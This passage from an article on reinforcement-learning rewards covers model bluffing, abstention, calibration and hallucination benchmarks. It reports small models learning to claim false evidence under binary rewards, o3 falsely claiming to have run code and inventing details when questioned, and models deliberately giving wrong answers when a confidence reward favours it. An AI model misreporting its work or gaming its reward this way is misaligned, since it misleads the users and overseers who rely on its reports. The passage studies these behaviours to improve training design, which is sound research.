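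The researchers repeated this with other models and difficulty levels. They counted a run as collapsed if the final share of honest verdicts was at most 20%, and as surviving if it was at least 60%. The table gives the two ratios on either side of the change between collapse and survival. It omits their experiment on abstention, which fits better with the later discussion of rewards.

| Task and starting model | p before training | Nearest ratio pr/b at which every run collapsed | Nearest ratio pr/b at which every run survived |
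|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after practice | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after practice | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |

"Practice" here means earlier reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid evidence, with b set to zero. During that training, the models remained at least 90% honest.

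No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Some runs slightly below 1 survived, and the researchers used a control to find out why. In this control, called the lottery, the honest verdict earned r with a probability equal to the starting model's p, whether or not the evidence was valid. At the start, the lottery and the real check gave the same average reward, but the model could earn more by improving its evidence only under the real check.

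At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell sharply in all four runs with the real check, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four lottery runs, it fell to 1% or less. In the checked runs, the chance that new evidence passed rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1 before the honest verdicts disappeared. Across nine matched pairs of runs that started below 1, honesty survived in five of the checked runs, collapsed in two and ended in between in the other two. It collapsed in all nine lottery runs.

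Before testing the harder Datalog problems at a ratio of 0.92, the researchers also recorded a prediction. They gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and expected every lottery run to collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, though they ended between 20% and 47% honest, while all the lottery runs ended below 1%. When the same model first practiced with a more generous reward, it then stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs at the original values of b and r, because its evidence now passed often enough to raise the ratio to 1.07.

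In the code task, a ratio slightly above 1 wasn't enough to keep the model honest throughout training. At 1.25, the Qwen model went from reporting 66% of the bugs to none, and had recovered only to 39% when training ended. This happened because of the spillover described earlier, in which updates from the correct programs also made the model more likely to call buggy ones correct. The spillover at first raised the ratio needed for honesty to about 2.1, but it faded once the model had learned to recognise nearly all the correct programs.

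A much larger reward for reporting bugs caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two models reported 93% and 87% of the bugs but recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, they still recognised 79% and 78%. So a developer can't prevent bluffing just by making the reward for evidence as large as possible.

The models that collapsed on Datalog still had the information they needed. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell derivable problems from underivable ones. They then applied it to ten collapsed models. In 92% to 99% of pairs, the probe still scored the derivable problem higher than the underivable one. But the scores of the underivable problems had shifted so far that, with its original cutoff, the probe labelled 55%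 to 98% of them derivable. Someone monitoring such a model could still use the probe to tell the problems apart, but would need to adjust the cutoff first. This supports calling the behaviour a bluff, since the models' internal activity still distinguished cases that their answers no longer distinguished.

All these models had fewer than 4 billion parameters, and many of the ratios in the table, including all those for code, rest on a single run. The experiments also rewarded every bluff, whereas a developer could use hidden tests to catch some of the buggy programs. If the tests missed a share f of them, a bluff would bring an average reward of only fb, and the same reasoning suggests that pr would have to exceed fb instead of b to favor honesty. With tests that catch nine bugs in ten, the reward for evidence could be ten times smaller. That estimate would be too optimistic if the model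 learned which bugs the tests tend to miss and bluffed only on those.

### Claims about work that never happened

Models have also made false claims about their own work. In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code in tests where it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the result into its answer. When users questioned such claims, it often defended them by inventing more details.

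Beyond these observations of what o3 wrote, Transluce suggested that rewards for correct outcomes might have contributed to this behavior, because they give a model no reason to admit that it can't do something. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI confirms that it trained these models with large-scale reinforcement learning and that they can use tools such as Python while reasoning. The use of reinforcement learning makes the explanation plausible, but such training can also include rewards that depend on more than the final answer.

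Transluce proposed several other explanations. A model trained with a code tool may act as though it has one even when it doesn't. Human raters may have preferred confident claims that they couldn't check. The system also removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so when a user asked how it had reached a result, the model had no record of the steps and might make some up. That could explain the details it invented under questioning, but not its original claim to have run code.

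Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce unsupported claims in small models when those claims are rewarded. If the reward depends only on the answer that follows, a claim to have run code is not rewarded directly. It would then become more common only if attempts containing it were correct more often, or as a side effect of other updates. No published experiment appears to have distinguished between these possibilities in a model like o3.

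Developers could test whether the reward causes false claims about tool use by training two copies of a model on the same tasks. One copy would earn a reward for every correct answer. The other would earn it only if its claims about using tools also matched the system's log of what it had run. If false claims became more common in the first copy but not in the second, the first copy's reward would be the likely cause. The check would take little extra work, because a system that runs code for a model can record each run.

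## What the habit costs when there is only one attempt

When a model's only response goes straight to a user, nothing filters out wrong answers. A model with a habit of guessing answers when it should abstain. If it has also learned to vary its answers across several attempts, it often gives an answer that is less likely to be correct than its best one.

Both drawbacks appear in the earlier example, where a birthday was 4 March with probability 0.6, 4 May with 0.3 and 9 August with 0.1. The earlier formula, p − (1 − p)L, gives the scores for a model that always answers.

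| How the model responds | Chance of being right | Score with L = 1 | Score with L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 March | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Best mix for four attempts | 0.43 | −0.14 | −1.28 |
| Best mix for twenty attempts | 0.35 | −0.30 | −1.60 |
| Always abstains | none | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer 4 March, because 60% is above the confidence threshold of 50%. The mix for four attempts scores lower than abstaining. It is right 17 percentage points less often than the top answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + L points less than a correct one. The mix therefore scores on average 0.34 points less than the top answer when the penalty is 1, and 0.68 less when it is 3.

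With a penalty of 3, even the top answer is below the 75% threshold. The mix then loses 1.28 points, 0.60 from answering instead of abstaining and 0.68 from choosing the date at random.

A developer can make the choice less random without retraining the model by lowering the temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model that picks its date in a single token would give 4 March every time. Lowering the temperature is less reliable for a reasoning model, because the answer at the end of its most likely chain of reasoning may not be its most common answer. A lower temperature also does not change the 0.60 points, because the model still answers when it should abstain.

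### What a single draw hides

Over many runs, the mix for four attempts gives 4 March 51% of the time, 4 May 38% and 9 August 11%. Those shares reflect the model's uncertainty fairly well, but a user who asks once sees only one date. If she gets 9 August, which has a one-in-ten chance of being right, the response may read exactly like one that gives 4 March.

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. The answers were a statistical term, an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all of them wrong. Someone who asked only one model would have had no conflicting answers to warn them of the error.

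A program can recover part of this information by asking the same model twice and delivering the answer only if the two responses match. Two draws from the four-attempt mix match 42% of the time, and the matching date is right in 48% of those cases. The expected score rises from −0.14 to −0.02 with a penalty of 1, and from −1.28 to −0.45 with a penalty of 3. Abstaining every time would still score better, because two matching draws are weak evidence. With a hundred draws, the program could estimate the shares fairly accurately, then deliver 4 March when the penalty is 1 and abstain when it is 3, but this would take a hundred times as much computation as a single draw.

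Kalai and colleagues tried the two-draw version on SimpleQA with four models. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the program returned the first one; otherwise it abstained. The table covers the runs in which the questions didn't state the scoring. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the reported accuracy and penalised scores, so they may be off by a point.

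| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | No answer, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model. It raises a model's score once the error penalty exceeds the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong ones removed. This ratio is 7/30, or about 0.23, for GPT-5 and 10/19, or about 0.53, for Gemini 3 Pro. With no penalty, the check lowers every model's score. It also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

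Comparing answers fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. If it gives 4 March every time, the two draws always match, and 40% of the delivered dates are still wrong. Comparison also misses errors when a model varies between two wrong answers. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word has only one D. With two possible answers, two independent draws match at least half the time, and here every match would be wrong.

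This gives pass@k training one advantage in single-attempt use. A model that varies its answers does worse on a single draw, but a program that compares several of its draws can detect more of its uncertainty. With a penalty of 3, the four-attempt mix scores −0.45 with the check, while a model that always gives 4 March stays at −0.60 because the check never changes its answer.

### Accuracy and errors in released models

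The trade between accuracy and errors is easy to see in two OpenAI models from 2025. When OpenAI announced the hallucination paper that September, Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA results from the GPT-5 system card as their example. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. (The 2026 rerun described earlier gave somewhat different figures but the same pattern.)

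Per hundred questions, o4-mini gives two more correct answers than the other model and 49 more wrong ones. A user should prefer it only if a wrong answer does less than 2/49, or about 4%, as much harm as a correct one does good. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and the other model scores −4, while a model that declined every question would score zero.

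*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures from a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is an error penalty of 1. A model that declined every question would score zero. In November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

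Scores have risen a lot since then. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking with 44. In October, Artificial Analysis released a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, without the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads that version with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Models score almost the same on the published questions as on the private ones, so they probably haven't just memorised the published answers.

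Accuracy alone gives a different ranking, with Claude Fable 5.1 first at 68% and Gemini 4 Carbon outside the top three. Since its score is 46, Claude Fable 5.1 must have answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who cares only about correct answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon is better once the error penalty exceeds about 0.54.

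Sources define "hallucination rate" differently, so their figures may not be comparable. OpenAI's announcement uses the term for wrong answers as a share of all questions. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A user who has just received an answer might prefer to know what share of the answers given is wrong. The table applies all three definitions to the same models. The two benchmarks use different questions, so only models on the same benchmark can be compared.

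| Model and benchmark | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of responses that aren't correct | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 33% | 54% |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 99% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

About three-quarters of Claude Fable 5.1's answers are right, even though its rate is 69%. The rate is high because when the model doesn't answer a question correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

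A low rate isn't enough to make a model useful, either, since a model that always declined would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the revised benchmark, at 4%, but its main score is outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In September, the model with the lowest rate, at 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, which is very small.

The most accurate model has usually not had the lowest hallucination rate. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 first for accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the highest accuracy for GPT-5.5 (57%) and the lowest hallucination rate for Grok 4.20 (17%). Developers who choose models by accuracy will therefore often pick a different model than developers who try to limit errors.

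### How leaderboards pass the habit on

A benchmark can encourage guessing even if no developer trains on it. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, model designs and algorithms. The consistency check described above, for example, would remove about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers but lower its accuracy by ten points. On AA-Omniscience, the three most accurate entries are only one point apart, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a strong reason to leave the check out.

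To find out how common this incentive is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four popular leaderboards in June 2025. These included SWE-bench and tests of graduate-level science, competition maths, multi-step reasoning and following instructions. Only WildBench, which uses a language model to grade responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale, gave any credit for uncertainty. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some factual errors, so "I don't know" could score lower than a partly invented answer.

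Humanity's Last Exam, which presents 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields, also reports how far models' stated confidence is from their accuracy. This calibration error was above 70% for most models. But the main ranking uses accuracy alone, and calibration error doesn't measure how often a model gives false answers. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always answered wrongly and always stated a confidence of 0% would have no calibration error.

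The survey is more than a year old, and at least one prominent ranking now gives some weight to errors. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' main index combines nine evaluations, including AA-Omniscience, which counts for 15% of the total (10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate), according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Even this small weight can make a careless guess unprofitable. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and declines 360. It earns 6 of the 10 points for accuracy. Its hallucination rate is 40/400, or 10%, which earns 4.5 of the 5 points for avoiding hallucination, for a total of 10.5. If it instead guesses on 100 of the declined questions and gets half right, its accuracy score rises to 6.5. But its hallucination rate rises to 90/350, or about 26%, which lowers that score to 3.7 and the total to 10.2.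 At least 64 of the 100 guesses would have to be right for the total to rise.

None of the other eight evaluations has a separate component for avoiding wrong answers. Several count only whether a single attempt succeeds. AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows, gives no credit for a task if the agent does something forbidden, so an agent can do better by skipping a risky step, but it still gets no credit if it declines the whole task. In AA-Briefcase, which tests longer business projects, an agent may abandon an impossible task, but the instructions forbid doing so "to escape difficulty".

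### The case for answering anyway

Abstaining can also be a mistake. With a penalty of 1, a model that declines to give 4 March loses the user an expected 0.20 points. With a penalty of 0.2, the threshold for answering is only about 17%, so even 4 May would be worth giving if 4 March weren't available. In the SimpleQA experiment, the consistency check withheld about a quarter of Grok 4's correct answers.

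Many users can check an answer themselves. A programmer can run a suggested command and see whether it works, and someone given a possible birthday can search for the name and date together. A wrong guess then wastes a little time, while a right one may save a lot.

The right penalty depends on what the user will do with the answer. For example, Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They also note that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public guidelines for its models, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't attach numbers to the ranking. This ranking implies a penalty above zero, but it doesn't determine a confidence threshold. A model that abstains more often isn't necessarily closer to what its users want.

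A labelled guess leaves this decision to the user. Suppose the model responds "probably 4 March, about 60% sure". A user with a penalty of 1 can act on the date and expect 0.20 points, while a user with a penalty of 3 can ignore it and score 0. If users are split evenly between the two penalties, the labelled guess is worth 0.10 points on average. Giving everyone the bare date would average −0.20, and abstaining would give 0.

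The label helps only if it is accurate and people take notice of it. If the response had been labeled 90% confident, the more cautious users would also have relied on the date, and the average would have fallen back to −0.20. Wording does seem to influence people. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right ones that sounded hesitant. But they add that hedging gives users no useful information if a model hedges every response.

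Some users will ignore even a good label, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding a doubtful answer may be better for them. In the example, the labelled guess is still better than abstaining as long as fewer than a third of the cautious users ignore the label.

A model can also give a less specific answer that is more likely to be right. "4 March or 4 May" has a 90% chance of being right, above the 75% threshold for a penalty of 3. If a wrong pair loses the same 3 points as a wrong date, the pair is worth giving if a correct pair earns more than a third of the credit for a correct single date. Binary grading would normally count such an answer as wrong. The 2025 preprint illustrates the same point with "Sometime in autumn", which is less specific than "September 30" but more honest if the model only knows the season.

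### Separating guesses from honest mistakes

The figures for released models can't show how much of their guessing comes from binary-graded training or from training for best-of-k use. Two models such as gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini may differ in training text, size and later training, as well as in the reward for abstaining. Pretraining already produces plausible false dates, and a developer who selects models by accuracy favours guessing even if the training rewards don't. Instructions also affect guessing, since GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining in the rerun once the questions stated the scoring.

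The small-model experiments described earlier can isolate the effect of a reward because the researchers changed the reward and kept the starting model and questions the same. Applying their results to a released model would require its developer to publish the model's abstention rates before and after each training stage, or to release a copy from every stage, as the developers of Tülu 3 did.

Counting wrong answers doesn't measure how much a model guesses. Consider a perfectly calibrated model that answers 90 out of 100 questions with 76% confidence in each and declines the other ten. It would get about 68 right and about 22 wrong, the same figures as Claude Fable 5.1. Its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, would also be 69%. Yet with an error penalty of 1, every one of those answers would be worth giving, because 76% is well above the 50% threshold. A different model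 could produce the same totals by answering some questions with near certainty and guessing blindly at others. To tell the two models apart, an evaluator would need to know how confident each was in each answer.

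## Rewards that make abstaining pay

The simplest reward that encourages abstaining gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. Answering is then better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above the confidence threshold, L/(1 + L). Training with such rewards does make models abstain, but it is harder to get them to abstain on the right questions.

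### The group of eight with an error penalty

With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the rewards for the earlier group of eight attempts (two correct, four wrong and two abstaining) add up to −2, for an average of −0.25.

| Kind of attempt | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +1.25 | +2.5 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.75 | −3.0 |
| Abstaining | 2 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.5 |

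Under binary rewards, the six answers had a total advantage of +0.5. Here the total is −0.5, so the update makes the model less likely to answer this question. It should be less likely to answer, because only a third of its answers are correct and the threshold is one half. Whenever a group contains both answers and abstentions, the update makes answering more likely if the answers' points add up to more than zero. In this group they add up to 2 − 4L, so any penalty L above 0.5 makes answering less likely.

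The penalty also makes questions with no answer useful for training, which they aren't under binary rewards. If a model guesses six times and abstains twice on such a question, a penalty of 1 makes the average reward −0.75, so each abstention has an advantage of +0.75 and each guess −0.25.

But training with the penalty can't teach a model to abstain if none of its attempts abstains. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* shows this with a scale on which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t. If all eight attempts answer, raising t lowers every reward and their average by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. With rewards of 1 and −L, a larger penalty multiplies all the advantages by the same factor, which still doesn't favour abstaining. If a model abstains on 2% of its attempts, only about 15% of its groups of eight include an abstention. A model that never abstains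 gets no direct push to start, however large the penalty.

### A switch for all questions at once

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment on primary-school maths, described earlier for its two extreme outcomes, also shows what happens between them. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and let it end each response with either a number or "I don't know". Before training, 70.1% of its answers were correct. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same on average when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value, then tested it on 500 other problems.

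| Penalty L | Multiple of 2.34 | Confidence threshold | Runs | Test problems on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 0.90 | 2 | at least 99% in both |

At a penalty of 2.93, answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model was at least 75% accurate. The model started below that but kept answering, and its accuracy on the training problems passed 75% within 40 steps, before the penalty had trained it to abstain. Accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in a run at the lowest penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained, so the improvement did not come only from skipping hard problems. At a penalty of 9.38, answering required 90% accuracy. The two runs at that penalty reached only 80% and 77%, and the model had stopped answering by step 50 in one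 and step 80 in the other.

A calibrated model would have decided problem by problem whether to answer. At a penalty of 9.38, it would still have answered the problems it almost always solved, but the trained model did not. At the two penalties below 2.34, the trained model still answered most of the problems on which its success rate was below the threshold.

For example, suppose the model has a 95% success rate on half the problems and 45% on the other half, which averages 70%, and every update changes its tendency to answer by the same amount on both halves. With a penalty of 2, an answer earns an average of 0.85 on the easier problems and −0.65 on the harder ones. The sum is positive, so the model learns to answer both. With a penalty of 3, the averages are 0.8 and −1.2. The sum is negative, so the model learns to abstain on both. At either penalty, it would do better to answer the easier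 problems and abstain on the harder ones, but it can only learn to do that if updates affect the two halves differently.

The run at 2.93 showed some of this selectivity. The model abstained on 11% of the test problems that it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others. Longer training might have increased this selectivity, but the evidence is one run of a small model.

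Once a model abstains on every question, every reward is zero and training can't get it to answer again. Bottman and Oblomkov describe the same danger in two other projects. In Reinforced Hesitation (2025), Mohamadi and colleagues saw excessive abstention disappear during training under one penalty, but under a harsher one the model ended up abstaining on everything. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed three-level reward made the model settle into abstaining too early, so their method, KARL, lets the model explore before it learns when to abstain.

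Starting with a low penalty might help for the same reason. In the run where accuracy rose to 79%, the break-even penalty rose from 2.34 to about 3.8. If a developer then raised the penalty to 3.5, answering would still earn the model a positive reward on average. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with lenient rewards and making them stricter later. This worked on their Datalog task, but they didn't test it on abstention.

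### One model for several penalties

A model trained with a single penalty can suit only some of its users. TruthRL, a 2025 method, always uses a penalty of 1, while Reinforced Hesitation, from the same year, trains a separate model for each penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026). Mohamadi and colleagues argue that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk.

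Wu and colleagues nevertheless tried to train one. They drew a threshold t at random for each question, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to match. The model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the threshold. According to He and colleagues, this failure arises because standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group consists of four wrong answers and four abstentions, the rewards are −L and 0, and the division turns the advantages into −1 and +1 whether the penalty L is 0.1 or 9. The size of the penalty likewise has no effect on the advantages in any other group with only two different rewards. It can affect them only in a group that contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

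The division can even replace the intended threshold with a different one. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight answers and the other seven abstain. After the division, the answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. On average, the update therefore favours answering whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Bottman and Oblomkov cite Che and colleagues' proof of this effect. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 to get a 90% threshold could thus end up training the model to use a 50% threshold on questions it rarely answers.

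He and colleagues leave out the division in their own method, RLEC. Without it, a few questions with high thresholds can dominate an update, because the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. They multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, which doesn't change the threshold, and raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. For a threshold of 0.9, the rewards for right and wrong answers start at 1 and −9 and end at 0.1 and −0.9. The large early penalties help the model learn to abstain, and shrinking them later keeps training stable.

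They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 maths and reading questions, with thresholds between 0 and 0.9, and tested it on eight benchmarks. This one small model learned to respond to different penalties. As the requested threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with binary rewards, TruthRL or Wu and colleagues' method barely changed.

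But 81% is still below the 90% requested. A model with exact estimates of its chances would exceed 90%, because it would answer only when its chance of being right was above 90%. The higher threshold also removed right answers. If the averages are treated as totals, it removed about 14 per hundred questions, along with 16 wrong ones.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* had less success with Qwen3-14B, even though its training left out the division too. When the requested threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions the model answered on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, fell by only two percentage points. It fell about as much in a control whose reward ignored the requested threshold. One likely reason is the scale of the rewards, which were 1 − t and −t throughout. This corresponds to b = 1 in RLEC, and He and colleagues report that fixing b at 1 can make it harder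 for a model to learn when to abstain. The training also used far fewer questions, 504 instead of 30,000.

Earlier experiments in the same project compared this kind of reward with binary rewards, using three models and two sets of factual questions. When the scoring penalized errors, the models trained with an error penalty scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. However, in five of the six they still scored below the zero that a model would get by always abstaining. Training with the penalty had removed many harmful guesses, but the remaining answers were not reliable enough to be worth giving.

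### A separate judge of answers

The same project also left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. The researchers collected four answers to each of 2,000 questions, marked them right or wrong, and trained the selector to predict the mark. The table gives results averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, with scores on the scale of 1 − t, 0 and −t. The reinforcement learning row shows the version trained at several thresholds with matching rewards.

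| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Score on TriviaQA | Score on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalties | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Original model with selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | none | none | 0 | 0 |

The selector answered more questions than the model trained with penalties, made fewer errors, and took less computing time to train. It also beat a simpler confidence filter in all three training runs, whereas the effects of the changes to reinforcement learning varied too much between runs for a conclusive comparison. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, even the selector did worse than always abstaining, because it had been trained on TriviaQA answers and didn't generalize well enough to the new questions.

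Grading errors matter more when wrong answers are penalized. When the researchers reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong because the wording didn't match the reference. They chose the responses partly by their automatic marks, so the sample doesn't give an overall error rate. But suppose a grader rejects 15% of correct answers, and a model has an 85% chance of being right. The grader would accept its answer only 72% of the time, below the 75% needed to justify answering when the penalty is 3. Training would then teach the model to abstain when it should answer.

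### Paying for honest confidence

A developer can also ask for a stated confidence with every answer and reward its accuracy. The RLCR reward described earlier does this by subtracting the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the result. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

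In the last form, stating any confidence other than p subtracts (q − p)², so the best confidence to state is p. An honest model then scores p² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In the birthday example, "4 March, 60% sure" scores 0.36 on average. Claiming 90% for the same date scores 0.27, and "4 May, 30% sure" scores 0.09.

The reward still favours a guess over an abstention. If the grader counts "I don't know" as wrong, that answer earns at most 0, and only when the stated confidence is 0%. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, given with a stated confidence of 10%, earns 0.01 on average. The three-level reward, by contrast, trains the model to withhold such a guess instead of stating it with low confidence.

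Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B. One training set used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. They removed one or both of those passages from two-thirds of the examples so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

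| Training and test | Accuracy, binary reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, binary reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind of questions | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other benchmarks | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths, same kind of questions | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths, five other benchmarks | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

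RLCR cut the calibration error by more than half in three of the four comparisons and by almost half in the other, with little change in accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model trained with binary rewards gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only half the time, which is no better than chance. After RLCR, the figure was 69%, which is useful but still far from perfect, despite the low calibration error.

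The average gap of more than 20 percentage points on unfamiliar questions is large enough to mislead a user. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could still be highly confident in several contradictory answers to one question. On HotpotQA, its confidence in the different answers added up to about 100%, as it should when only one can be right. On other benchmarks, the total was often higher.

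Some of the improvement came from making the model write out its doubts before it stated a confidence. But when Damani and colleagues gave the same instruction to the model trained with binary rewards, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without writing out its doubts, so the reward mattered much more than the instruction.

### Scores that reward deliberate errors

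A reward for honest confidence can backfire if it scores a certain failure above an honest attempt that might succeed. Under the Brier score alone, with no point for a correct answer, an honest model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0%, it loses nothing. RLCR adds a point for a correct answer, which is just large enough to prevent this. If the developer doubles the weight of the Brier score, an honest model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p² − p. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so a deliberate wrong answer again scores better.

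Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn this trick. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards, some based on the logarithmic score, which is ln(q) for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. For each reward, the table shows what an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn and the model's accuracy after training. A deliberate error with a confidence close to 0% earns about 0 under all of them.

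| Reward | Expected reward for honesty at p = 0.3 | Accuracy, easier DeepMath problems | Accuracy, easy HotpotQA | Accuracy, hard HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 51% | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | −0.12 | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | −0.31 | 0% | 20% | 2% |
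| Brier score only | −0.21 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic score only | −0.61 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled Brier score, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as the formula predicts. Some responses just gave "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. These apparent abstentions occur because the reward favors giving up, even when nobody has decided that errors are harmful enough to justify it.

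A bad reward doesn't always have this effect. On BigMath, another set of maths problems, accuracy with the doubled Brier score stayed within half a percentage point of the correctness-only result, even on hard problems the model solved only a third of the time. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the problem appears. They found that a logarithmic score with a much smaller weight kept accuracy close to normal, so the weight matters as well as the type of score.

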